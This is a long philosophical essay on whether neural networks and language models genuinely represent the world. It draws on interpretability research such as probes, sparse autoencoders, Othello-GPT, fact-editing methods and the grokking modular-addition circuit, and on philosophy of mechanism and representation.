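Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text is about. They imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and eventually replaces one of the correspondents. It can send a plausible reply to a message about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and cannot connect the word to one. Anders Søgaard answered in 2023 that structural correspondence could provide this connection, since a model's internal states may be arranged like the things the words describe.

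Researchers have found such arrangements in language models. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues gave three language models prompts containing colour words and found that the similarities between the resulting activity patterns modestly matched the similarities between the colours. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later trained linear probes that could read the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from a model's activity. Neither result shows that the models use these arrangements.

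In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) identifies the rival explanation for a resemblance between a model's activity and colours. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that reflect how the colours look, so a model might exploit only a match between its activity and the statistics of colour words. Its activity would then resemble the colours themselves as a by-product.

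Jack Merullo and colleagues found some evidence that models are sensitive to relations between their activity patterns. When a model answered a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers added a vector, which turned an activity pattern that would have produced "Poland" into one that produced "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model processed China or Somalia often produced "Beijing" or "Mogadishu", or at least made the right answer more likely, but it had no effect in 37% of cases.

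Whether the match with the real world explains the model's success depends on what counts as success. Suppose that Poland moved its capital to Kraków and the news had not yet spread. "Warsaw" would be the wrong answer to a question about Poland's capital but still a good prediction of what people write. Harding lets the researcher choose the task on which success is judged, whereas Williams, following Shea, identifies it from the outcomes that shaped the model's behaviour during training. The first stage of training rewards probable text, but many models then go through a second stage that rewards answers people rate as helpful and honest. Williams argues that such models can acquire the task of giving true answers. That seems too strong, because raters reward answers they believe to be true. If most of them thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, this training would reward "Sydney".

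Williams proposes an experiment that could distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would adjust a model's activation space to match the real pairing of countries and capitals more closely, then adjust it to match the pairings most common in text, which probably link Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos. The adjustment that improves performance more would show which structure the model exploits. Yida Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. When they altered activity so that a probe's reading moved away from a city's true coordinates, two models became much worse at naming the city's country. But they did not test the rival structure. Their models had also completed only the first stage of training, so on Williams's account they should have measured how well the models predicted text instead of whether the answers were true.

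### Holism and sparse autoencoders

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, rejects the proposal that sparse autoencoders could offer a way to avoid holism. According to this proposal, if they break activity down into directions for royalty, masculinity and leadership, "king" might get its content from those parts and not from being close to "queen" and "prince".

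Reusable pieces can rebuild an activity pattern without being parts of its meaning. Grindrod imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten strips. Many strips would be interchangeable, but they would reveal nothing about what the words mean. The directions that autoencoders use as pieces also don't look like basic meanings. In one small model, four directions account for most of the activity for "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*, and the strongest responds to forms of the word "grow". A random sample from a larger model includes directions for roofs, air conditioning and legal citations. Some autoencoders have as many as 34 million directions, far more than the words whose meanings they would have to explain.

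The training penalty on total activity makes this worse. It favours directions for common combinations and can also leave gaps in general directions. An autoencoder with a direction for the name "Lily" may learn a second direction for women's names other than Lily, because then only one of the two has to be active at a time.

Grindrod concludes that the directions are further items in a network of meanings, on a par with words. On Grindrod's holistic view, two activation spaces give a word the same meaning to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both. This partly answers Fodor and Lepore, since two spaces can share most of a word's neighbours without sharing all their contents. But because the space is continuous, there is always a third direction between any two, so the network would have infinitely many meanings. Grindrod replies that we don't expect a meaning halfway between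 salt and air conditioning, but this intuition about language doesn't explain what in the model makes some directions meaningful and others not. The case against the directions being basic parts is also stronger than the case for holism, because there could be basic parts other than the directions the autoencoder found.

### Do separately trained models converge?

If networks discover structure that exists in the world, different networks should end up with similar arrangements. Culcu (2025) makes this point in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, a study of what machine-learning researchers assume about the structures they find. The paper uses "structuralism" for a family of views about whether structures are real, not for the view that representation is resemblance. Culcu classified three of five papers as treating structures as human constructions and none as treating them as real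 features of nature. Because one person classified only five papers, the study provides little evidence of what the field assumes, and researchers' assumptions don't establish what networks do.

In the best-known claim of convergence, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models approach a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, even when some learn from text and others from images. They compared pairs of models by counting how many of an item's nearest neighbours were the same in both. More capable language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

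Whether two networks have the same representation depends partly on the measure. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes a literature with many competing methods, and *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* points out that "the same" representation may mean the same geometry, the same neighbourhoods or something weaker. For example, two networks could arrange the shades of red identically and the shades of blue identically, but differ in how far the reds are from the blues. Comparing nearest neighbours would show perfect agreement, but Laakso and Cottrell's correlation could be much lower.

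Measures can also miss agreement between networks. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, consider networks that represent the same contents but mix them differently across their units. Comparing the units can make these networks look less alike than they are, and separating the mixed contents reveals the agreement.

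Networks that behave identically can still differ internally, as the rescaled pair network shows. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves a similar result for networks with several layers but no nonlinear functions such as ReLU. So when trained networks do converge on similar representations, something beyond their shared behaviour must explain it. It could be the structure of the world, but it could also be overlapping training data or similar training methods.

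Agreement between a text model and an image model is the most interesting case because their inputs have so little in common. The shared arrangement would then be unlikely to be an accident of one architecture or one kind of data, and Fodor and Lepore would have an example of very different systems with similarly arranged states. But people write about the world they see, so the statistics of their words partly mirror it. A text model would therefore come to resemble an image model even if it exploited only those statistics and did not represent the world.

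## Doubts that networks represent at all

Theories based on information, function and resemblance disagree about what makes a state represent one thing rather than another, but they all assume that some states represent. Some philosophers doubt this, or doubt that calling a state a representation explains anything. They can accept every result from probes and interventions, because a state can respond to a feature of the input and affect the output without representing that feature.

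### What job does a representation do?

Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, asks anyone who posits a representation to explain how a physical state comes to serve as one inside a system. He calls this the job description challenge. A theory of content doesn't meet it, because explaining why a state is about cats and not dogs doesn't explain what the state does that makes it stand for anything. The book's first chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, compares representations to genes. Biologists had a description of what genes do and could then look for the molecules that did it.

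Ramsey argues that connectionist theories fail the challenge. Modellers often say that a hidden unit represents something because it responds reliably to that thing and influences later units. Ramsey calls this the receptor notion and objects that such a unit is only a relay. A gun's firing pin moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement fires the cartridge, but nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger. Modellers also say that the weights as a whole encode what a network knows. According to Ramsey, this only restates that the network is disposed to produce certain outputs.

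If every internal state that responds to inputs and affects outputs is a representation, then any theory of a working mechanism would have to be representational. In a 2017 paper quoted by Yetman, Ramsey complained that the representational theory of mind was turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind".

Ramsey does accept maps and models as representations, and uses two driverless cars on an S-shaped track to illustrate how they differ from relays. One car has a rod that turns the steering wheel away from whatever pushes the rod inwards, and this rod is only a relay. The other car's front wheels turn with a rudder that moves along a groove, which serves as a map of the track.

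The line between the two is hard to draw. In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga discusses a cell in a cricket's ear that switches on when a bat's ultrasound is present. The cell fires faster when it is on, and the frequency of the sound is higher when a bat is near, so a relation between the cell's two states mirrors a relation between two situations. On a loose definition, that makes the cell a structural representation. Artiga's stricter definition, like Shea's account, requires the system to use the relation between the states, so the cell does not qualify. In *Representations gone mental*, Morgan (2013) objects that even plants have structural representations, so having them is not distinctive of minds. This objection matters less for neural networks, since a network could represent without having a mind.

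*Representation Re-construed* defends the receptor notion by restricting it to systems we regard as organisms, which excludes the gun. The restriction fits how biologists talk, but it is awkward for artificial networks. Whether a hidden unit represents a curve would depend on whether we regard the network as something like an organism, and no measurement of the unit would settle that.

### Memorisation and the game of Othello

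Another objection is that language models merely retrieve answers. A look-up table pairs each input with an output, and any finite function can be written as one. For example, a multiplication table up to 12 × 12 lists every product in that range but has no answer for 13 × 12. Some critics similarly describe language models as systems that stitch together or reproduce patterns from their training text. If that were all they did, explaining their output would not require representations of anything beyond those patterns.

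Yetman replies with two experiments. In the first, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves such as "F5" and "D6", without giving it the board or the rules. 99.99% of the next moves it proposed were legal. The researchers then trained it again without a quarter of the game tree and tested it on games from the whole tree. 99.98% of its moves were legal, although a table of memorised games would have had no entries for the missing quarter.

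Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model sixty examples of numerical colour codes with their names, then asked it to name codes from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the whole colour space, so that each code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same, the figure was 36%. When they shuffled the names at random, it was 13%. The model had probably not memorised the rotated pairs, so it must have used the relations between colours, though it was still wrong most of the time.

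A defender of retrieval could say that models retrieve approximate matches. Suppose a translation program stores "kitten" under its two-letter sequences, such as "ki" and "it". The word "kitty" isn't stored, but it shares more sequences with "kitten" than with "cat", so the program returns the French word for kitten. Yetman answers that the stored sequences already represent features of the input. Ramsey would ask why they count as representations and not just triggers, and Yetman's answer depends on the conditions about information and use set out earlier.

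Ruling out a look-up table does not meet Ramsey's challenge, because a system of relays can also handle new inputs. Yetman accepts that behaviour alone never shows whether a system represents anything. A driver who reaches a school by an unfamiliar route may have used a map, tried every street, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead there.

Evidence from inside the model is more relevant. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how Li and colleagues trained probes to read from Othello-GPT's activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Li and colleagues also altered the activity so that the probes' readings matched a different board. The model's next moves then tended to be legal for the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. Memorised games could not explain this, and a relay triggered by a single past move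 would not easily explain it.

This is close to the kind of result that would count against Ramsey's claim about connectionist networks. The altered squares work like marks on a map, since changing one changes the moves to suit the new position. The result would not count against Ramsey's standard for representation, because the network would have met it. But later work found that Othello-GPT computes the state of many squares with a large number of narrow rules, each covering a particular pattern of moves. The model may therefore use something like a board but compute it in a way that looks more like a set of relays.

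### Networks without separate beliefs

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon had already argued that some networks leave no room for beliefs. They begin from the common-sense view that beliefs are separate states that have meanings and cause behaviour, which they call propositional modularity. Henry, for example, can forget that the car keys are in the refrigerator and forget nothing else. Inspector Clouseau may know both that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs, and either fact would show that the butler lied about where he had been. On the common-sense view, there is an answer to which of the two beliefs led Clouseau to conclude that the butler lied.

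They then trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to classify 16 propositions as true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. A second network, Network B, learned the same 16 propositions and "Fish have eggs".

Ramsey and colleagues argue that no part of Network A stores "Dogs have fur". Each answer depends on many weights, each of which also affects many other answers, so it makes no sense to ask whether one stored proposition helped produce the answer about another. Networks A and B both count "Dogs have fur" as true, but their weights differ throughout. In connectionist terms, the networks that store this proposition form "a chaotically disjunctive set", whereas common sense treats people who believe it as a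 genuine psychological kind. Ramsey and colleagues do not argue that human memory works this way, but they conclude that if it does, there are no beliefs as commonly conceived, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston.

They also reject two attempts to find the beliefs elsewhere. The first identifies each belief with the pattern its proposition produces across the four hidden units. That pattern lasts only while the network is processing the proposition, whereas people keep their beliefs while asleep. The second avoids this problem by identifying each belief with a lasting disposition to produce the pattern. But the same weights underlie all the dispositions, so one cannot be active in an inference while another stays idle.

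The published input codes suggest that the example is weaker than the argument. Eight of the input units code the property, as follows.

| Property | Code | Units on | Answer for dogs or cats | Answer for fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 00001111 | 4 | true | not trained |
| paws | 00110011 | 4 | true | not trained |
| legs | 00111100 | 4 | true | false |
| fleas | 00111111 | 6 | true | false |
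| scales | 00110000 | 2 | false | true |
| fins | 00001100 | 2 | false | true |
| gills | 00000011 | 2 | false | true |

A network could get all sixteen answers right by checking whether the subject is a fish and whether at least four property units are on. The same rule gives the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", two propositions that were not in the training set and that Ramsey and colleagues cite as evidence that the network generalises. Whether Network A learned this rule is unknown. If it did, it has no separate state for each proposition because the rule works without storing sixteen propositions.

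Another problem is that the code for eggs, 11001000, creates an exception to the claim that every weight serves many propositions. No other property's code turns on the first two units, and backpropagation doesn't change a weight when the input unit it comes from is at zero. So in Network B, only "Fish have eggs" could have altered the eight weights from those two units, and resetting them would leave the other sixteen answers unchanged. The exception is an accident of the coding, and the network may also use shared weights to answer the question about eggs.

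Andy Clark replied in 1990 that Ramsey and colleagues had looked for common features at the wrong level. Cluster analysis had found nearly the same groupings of activity patterns in versions of NETtalk with completely different weights, so networks that seem unrelated at the level of weights may have features in common at a higher level. This is a good answer to the charge that the networks have nothing in common, but it does less to show which belief Clouseau used, because the activity patterns in the clusters are short-lived and Ramsey and colleagues had already rejected such patterns as beliefs.

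Smolensky argued in 1995 that connectionist theory can itself describe what such networks share. A network without hidden units, for example, answers "true" when the weights from its active inputs add up to more than some threshold. If we treat each possible setting of the weights as a point in a space, all the settings that produce "true" for "Dogs have fur" lie on one side of a flat boundary, so they form a single region rather than a chaotic set. Hidden units make the region's shape more complicated. But a critic could object that the region is defined by the answer, so being in it amounts to little more than answering correctly.

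### Editing one fact at a time

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding a hidden system that stores facts separately would seriously undermine their argument. Researchers can now look for such a system by trying to change single facts in language models.

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that treats one layer of a transformer as a memory. On this view, the activity pattern for a subject, called the key, retrieves a pattern for what the model associates with that subject. They made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by changing only that layer's weights, and the change carried over to many rephrased prompts.

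A layer with two inputs and one output shows why such edits can spread. An output of 1 means Paris and −1 means Rome. The key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0), the key for the Louvre is (0.6, 0.8), and the weights are (1, 0.5). Multiplying each key by the weights and adding the products gives 1 for both buildings.

| Weights | Eiffel Tower | Louvre |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5), before the edit | 1 | 1 |
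| (−1, 0.5), simplest edit | −1 | −0.2 |
| (−1, 2), edit that protects the Louvre | −1 | 1 |

The simplest edit also shifts the output for the Louvre slightly towards Rome, because the two keys overlap. The second edit changes the weights only in a direction perpendicular to the Louvre's key, so the output for the Louvre is still Paris. With only two inputs, no direction is perpendicular to two different keys, so this method could not also protect a third building. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which allow more perpendicular directions, but a model also has far more facts to protect. AlphaEdit, a method that Junfeng Fang and colleagues presented in 2025, uses the same idea to protect a large sample of existing facts and can make many more edits before the model deteriorates.

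Successfully editing a fact in a model doesn't show that the model stored it separately. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layers where tracing experiments located a fact were not reliably the best layers to edit. An edit may therefore override a fact without touching the place where the model stores it. Vaidehi Patil and colleagues tried to recover facts that editing had supposedly deleted from a model, and succeeded 38% of the time. A person who can still give an answer when asked the right question hasn't forgotten it, and a model whose edited facts can be recovered may likewise still store them.

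Edits also often fail to change related answers that should change. Roi Cohen and colleagues found that when a model was edited to learn a new fact about someone's parent, it often didn't update its answers about that person's siblings. Some failures like this are compatible with propositional modularity, since people also miss the consequences of what they believe. But if an edit changes the answer to one form of question and leaves most related answers the same, it has probably changed an association between words rather than a belief.

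Studies from 2025 suggest that editing is less precise than it first appeared. Wanli Yang and colleagues found that methods with reported success rates of about 96% succeeded only 38.5% of the time under more realistic conditions. Earlier tests had given the model the correct start of an answer when checking the rest. The methods failed badly after 1,000 edits in a row. Kento Nishi and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial facts about the order of entities in rings, and found that editing one fact distorted the arrangement of other entities in activation space. Ramsey and colleagues would expect this of a network whose facts share storage.

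Facts in language models are more separable than Ramsey and colleagues expected, since many edits leave most other answers intact, but less separable than common sense takes beliefs to be. It would count against their view if an editing method removed one fact from every form of question and every inference, left the rest alone, and still worked after thousands of edits. If instead every method that fully removed a fact also damaged unrelated ones, their description of Network A would probably apply to large models too.

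### The steam-engine governor

In 1995 Tim van Gelder, who had earlier defended compositional representations in networks, gave James Watt's governor as an example of a machine that controls its surroundings without representing them. The governor kept a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turned a spindle with two hinged, weighted arms. When the engine sped up, the arms swung outwards and partly closed the steam valve, and when it slowed down, they dropped and opened the valve.

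A programmer might have solved the problem in steps by measuring the speed, comparing it with the target, calculating a correction and adjusting the valve. This device would need symbols for the speed and the correction. The governor has no such steps. Van Gelder describes it with one equation for the arms' angle θ:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here ω is the engine's speed, n depends on the gearing, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is the friction. A second equation describes how the angle affects the engine through the valve. Van Gelder argues that the angle doesn't represent the speed, because each continuously affects the other and they correspond only when the system has settled. Arms half a metre long settle at about 38 degrees if the spindle turns at 5 radians per second, and at about 57 degrees if it turns at 6. If the spindle suddenly speeds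 up from 5 to 6, the arms are still at 38 degrees for a moment.

William Bechtel replied that the angle does represent the speed, because it carries information about the speed and the valve uses it. A thermometer also takes time to respond, so the delay is no objection, and a lagging reading could count as a misrepresentation. The governor seems to meet Harding's three criteria. Ramsey would take that as a reason to reject the criteria, since the arms look like just another relay.

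The comparison with the governor is weaker for current language models than for systems in constant contact with what they control. Within one step of a transformer, activity passes through the layers in one direction, so later states don't affect earlier ones. A model can also answer questions about Paris without any contact with Paris, whereas the governor can't respond to an engine that isn't attached to it. In 1994 Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that explanations without representation struggle most with absent or abstract things. Van Gelder's view would be weakened if researchers could predict how a network handles such things only by treating its states as stand-ins for them. Equations that gave the same predictions without mentioning anything outside the network would support his view.

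### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan's deflationary account keeps the word "representation" but does not make it part of the theory. On this view, a system's behaviour is explained by the mathematical function it computes and how it computes it. Richmond reports in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* that Egan regards statements about content as a gloss on that theory. The gloss helps us communicate and connects the mathematics to the ability we wanted to explain.

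The hand-built pair network fits this view well. It computes the same function whether its inputs stand for shapes, musical notes or prices. Moving it from one task to another would change what we say it represents but not how it works. The function also yields the network's wrong answer to 201, 1, 3, 2, but that answer counts as wrong only if we take the network to be judging whether items match. Egan can reply that the purpose of the gloss is to supply this connection to the task.

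Critics argue that deflationism faces a dilemma. If calling something a representation is only a useful way of talking, deflationism seems to agree with those who think there are no representations. If being a representation involves more than that, the usual task of defining representation remains, and the definition could include the role of scientists' interests.

Richmond tries to avoid the dilemma by asking what the concept of representation does for scientists instead of what representation is. Richmond proposes that the concept lets them use the structure of one thing as a model of another. An engineer who finds an unfamiliar computer can treat its circuits as standing for logical operations, then test whether the circuits behave as the logic predicts. Historians did something similar with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the positions of the sun and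 moon. They described a pin and slot inside it in terms of the moon's uneven motion, which gave them a model of how the parts moved.

Richmond calls this a realist account because such explanations can make true claims about a system's causal structure. An ecologist can correctly explain a fall in fish numbers by a loss of trees, even if biologists have no strict definition of a fish or a tree. By the same reasoning, neuroscientists can learn how a brain area works by treating it as representing faces, without first settling what representation is. To decide whether it represents faces or face-like objects, they would ask which description gives the better model.

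This seems right about how interpretability researchers work. Nobody can read the useful mathematical functions off the weights of a large model, so researchers guess a content, such as grammatical number, and use the guess to find the relevant computation. Content is therefore useful before the theory is finished, though Egan could accept that it helps discovery and still exclude it from the explanation. Richmond's account also does not explain why the structure of the environment would keep turning out to be a good model of a trained network. Presumably, training shaped the network to match its environment and use the match, which Shea would call representation. Richmond replies that such a history is neither necessary nor sufficient for the strategy to work.

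No single experiment could refute Egan's view, because any successful intervention can also be described mathematically. The strongest evidence against it would be repeated cases where descriptions of what networks represent led to correct predictions about their behavior on new kinds of input, while the best mathematical descriptions available without them did not. Truth probes could have provided an example, but the early ones failed when researchers added "not" to the statements being tested.

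## Explanation by parts, activities and organisation

On Egan's view, we explain a network by describing the function it computes and how it computes it. Biologists also explain by describing how things work, but they name the parts involved. For example, they explain how the heart moves blood by describing its chambers and valves and the order in which these contract and close. Since the 1990s, philosophers known as the new mechanists have tried to say what such explanations must contain. Research called "mechanistic interpretability" may not aim at explanations of this kind, because the term is used in several ways. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses, from a strict one that requires evidence about causal mechanisms to a loose one that covers all research on interpreting AI.

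### What a mechanism is

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end condition. One of their examples is the channel that lets sodium into a nerve cell. A wave of positive charge reaches the channel and repels a positively charged, corkscrew-shaped stretch of its protein. The corkscrew turns and opens a pore, and sodium ions move through it into the cell. The entities are the protein and the ions, and the activities are repelling, turning, opening and moving. Machamer and colleagues insist on activities because a list of entities and their properties leaves out how one stage brings about the next.

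William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen's 2005 definition requires a mechanism to perform a function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), many philosophers now accept a minimal definition that requires neither function nor regularity, so something that happens only once can also have a mechanism. All versions start with a phenomenon, which determines which parts belong to the mechanism. A body or a network has mechanisms for the particular things it does, rather than a mechanism in general.

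In the hand-built pair network, the phenomenon is that the network tells whether two pairs are related in the same way. The parts are its units, and their activities are adding up weighted inputs and setting negative sums to zero. Organisation distinguishes a mechanism from a heap of the same parts. Suppose we rewire the network so that the second layer groups h1 with h3 and h2 with h4, instead of h1 with h2 and h3 with h4. Every unit still performs the same activities, but the input 3, 1, 6, 2 now produces sums of 6 and 0 instead of 2 and 4. The network wrongly outputs "different relations", although neither pair matches.

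Parts can have mechanisms of their own. When someone touches the head of the roundworm *C. elegans*, the worm backs away. The explanation starts with the whole worm, then covers its muscles and neurons, then the receptors on those neurons and the ions that pass through them. On Carl Craver's 2007 view, one thing is at a lower level than another only if it is a working part of that other thing, so no single set of levels runs through the whole of nature. Each field also has a level below which its explanations don't usually go, which Machamer and colleagues call bottoming out. Molecular biologists in 1999, for example, seldom went below molecules and chemical bonds.

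### Sketches and full explanations

A complete description of a mechanism has no gaps between the start and the end. If we write the stages as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and there is a gap wherever nobody can say what that activity is. Machamer and colleagues call a description with such gaps a sketch. A schema also leaves out detail, but scientists could fill it in. "DNA → RNA → protein" is a schema because biologists know what activities the arrows stand for.

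Early sketches of that schema failed in different ways. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins that included the energy supply and the site of assembly, but nothing that could put the amino acids in the right order. James Watson addressed the order in a 1954 diagram, proposing that RNA had holes of different shapes and that each amino acid dropped into the hole that fitted it. This proposal had no obvious gap, but it was wrong. The RNA in the places where cells assemble proteins turned out to be much alike across species whose proteins differ. New mechanists therefore distinguish accounts of how something could work from accounts of how it actually works, and the first kind can be just as easy to understand.

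Many well-known results about language models are sketches in this sense. For example, some models complete "ABABA" with "B" using induction heads, a pair of attention heads that find an earlier "A" and attend to what came after it. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that under the strictest definition of "mechanistic", which requires a complete causal path from input to output, this explanation covers only part of the path. It doesn't explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern or how it gets from attending to "B" to predicting "B".

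### Which parts belong?

Most of what is inside a worm has nothing to do with backing away from a touch, and an explanation should leave it out. Craver's test for what belongs is mutual manipulability. As Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate it, the activity of a component X belongs to the mechanism for what a system S does if:

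1. X is part of S;
2. some change to X's activity changes what S does;
3. some change to what S does changes X's activity.

For a touch-sensitive neuron, an experimenter could silence the neuron and see whether the worm still backs away, then make the worm back away and see whether the neuron fires. The second test helps to exclude parts that only provide background support. Stopping someone's heart stops them reading, but getting them to read barely changes their heartbeat. Craver offered the conditions as sufficient, not as necessary.

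The problem arises because the test uses the idea of intervention from James Woodward's theory of causation, in which an ideal intervention on a cause affects the outcome only through that cause. But a system's behaviour consists of what its parts do, so changing the behaviour already involves changing what some of the parts do. For example, a neuron's electrical spike includes its rising phase, and anything that alters the spike as a whole also alters at least one of its phases. Philosophers call an intervention that changes several relevant things at once "fat-handed". Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter concluded in 2016 that the test is incoherent. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, also holds that the requirements on interventions rule the test out. Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini have since tried to use the problem as evidence, arguing that if every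 way of changing the behaviour also changes certain parts, the best explanation is that the behaviour consists partly of what those parts do.

Craver and colleagues keep the same experiments but describe them differently. When experimenters "change what the worm does", they actually change an input, by touching the head, and record the neuron. When they change the neuron, they observe an output, the movement. Both experiments test ordinary claims about causes that come before their effects, and together they place the neuron causally between touch and movement. The revised test also requires the activity that the experimenter produces in the neuron to match the activity that a touch produces. This seems to avoid the original difficulty, but it means giving up the idea that anyone intervenes on a whole.

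The revised test suits neural networks, where activity runs from an input through the layers to an output. An interchange intervention automatically meets the matching condition, because it gives a unit a value that the unit has for some real input. Passing the test shows that a part matters, but not what the part does. For example, unit k3 in the pair network passes, even though switching it usually doesn't change the answer in the way that switching a record of a match should.

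### Studying networks as biologists study organisms

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should investigate complex trained networks the way biologists investigate organisms. They object that most methods for explaining AI answer one narrow question at a time, such as which part of a picture influenced one classification. They want researchers to combine methods until they can describe how the parts of the whole system work together, because only that would let anyone predict what the system does in new situations.

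Their example is CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label correctly identifies the part of the picture that influenced CLIP, but doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the error easy to understand and similar errors easy to predict. By the new mechanists' standards, this explanation is still a sketch, because it identifies a part and what activates it but not how later layers combine the evidence from the word and the fruit.

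Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, adopts three steps from Bechtel's work on scientific discovery. Decomposition breaks a task into operations and a system into parts, localisation assigns the operations to the parts, and recomposition reassembles the parts in a model to see whether the model works. Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI did all three in 2021 with units that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They sorted the units of its first five layers into families and traced the weights between them. Simple stripe filters feed units for short lines, which feed units for longer lines and early curves, which feed the curve detectors. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow this description, and its curve detectors responded much like the trained ones.

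Rebuilding is a demanding test because a detector with a missing step would probably fail. Rebuilding alone can't rule out that the trained network works differently, since Watson's holes might also have assembled a protein if someone had built them. The evidence is better here because Cammarata and colleagues took the design from the trained network's connections.

Rabiza also considers whether a neural network is a mechanism, since its units are usually not physical objects. A computer simulates them by multiplying tables of numbers, and the same network can run on many kinds of hardware. Rabiza replies that a description of the network is a mechanism sketch that deliberately omits the physical details. The idea of bottoming out suggests a simpler reply. If biologists may stop at chemical bonds, interpretability researchers may stop at units and weights when explaining why the network gives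 the answers it gives. Explaining why it runs slowly on a phone would also require details of the hardware.

### From information to organisation

Researchers often establish one claim about a part of a network and then assert a different one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these claims by the evidence each one needs. Unit k3 is an example of how much they can differ.

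| Claim | Evidence it needs | Unit k3 in the pair network |
|---|---|---|
| Information is present | A probe can read it | k3 shows perfectly whether the first pair matches |
| Information is used | Changing it changes later activity in a way that fits | The answer fits the change in one case out of four |
| The part is causally relevant | Changing the part changes the output | It does, for some inputs |
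| The part has a certain causal role | Predictions from a stated operation come true | k3 cancels a remainder from k1 |
| The parts have a certain organisation | Changes to several parts or paths have the predicted joint effects | k3 depends on h1 and h2, and acts at the output alongside k1, k2 and k4 |

When both pairs differ and the first distance, a, is larger than the second, b, k1 passes on a − b, which would wrongly push the output above zero if k3 did not subtract 0.99a. If preventing this error is k3's role, fixing k3 at zero should cause new errors only when both pairs differ and a is more than 1.99 times b. This fits the earlier failure on 5, 1, 2, 4. If we swap the pairs to get 2, 4, 5, 1, the network still answers correctly without k3. Knowing only that k3 is relevant would not have let us predict which of the two inputs fails.

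Brains provide similar cases. Researchers can tell what category of thing someone is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which only some of that activity predicted how people categorised things.

One example of organisation comes from mice that had to remember a planned movement during a delay. Neurons in both halves of a motor area stay active in a way that predicts the movement. Each half might maintain the activity alone, both might maintain it redundantly, or each might depend on the other. In 2016, Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced one half, and its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both halves, the pattern did not return before the delay ended. So either half can maintain the plan, and the connection between them lets one restore the other, which no experiment on a single half could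 have shown.

### A network that adds on a circle

Neel Nanda and colleagues came close to a full mechanistic explanation of one small network in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The network adds modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer the rest almost perfectly.

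The network is a single-layer transformer. Each number first gets its own pattern of 128 activations, called its embedding. Four attention heads bring information about both numbers to the position where the answer will appear. Then 512 hidden units with ReLU process that information, and the output weights give each of the 113 possible answers a score. The answer with the highest score is the network's output.

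Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats numbers as angles. Choose a whole number k, called a frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. The number a then has the angle wa. Adding 113 to a turns the angle through k full circles and leaves it pointing the same way, which is just what addition on a clock requires. The network first turns the inputs a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles. It then combines these by multiplication:

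cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it scores each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is 1 when c is correct and lower for every other answer. With a single frequency, though, some wrong answers score very close to 1. The analysed network added the scores from five frequencies. Here are three possible answers to 100 + 50, with all frequencies weighted equally for simplicity.

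| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 36 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 29 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

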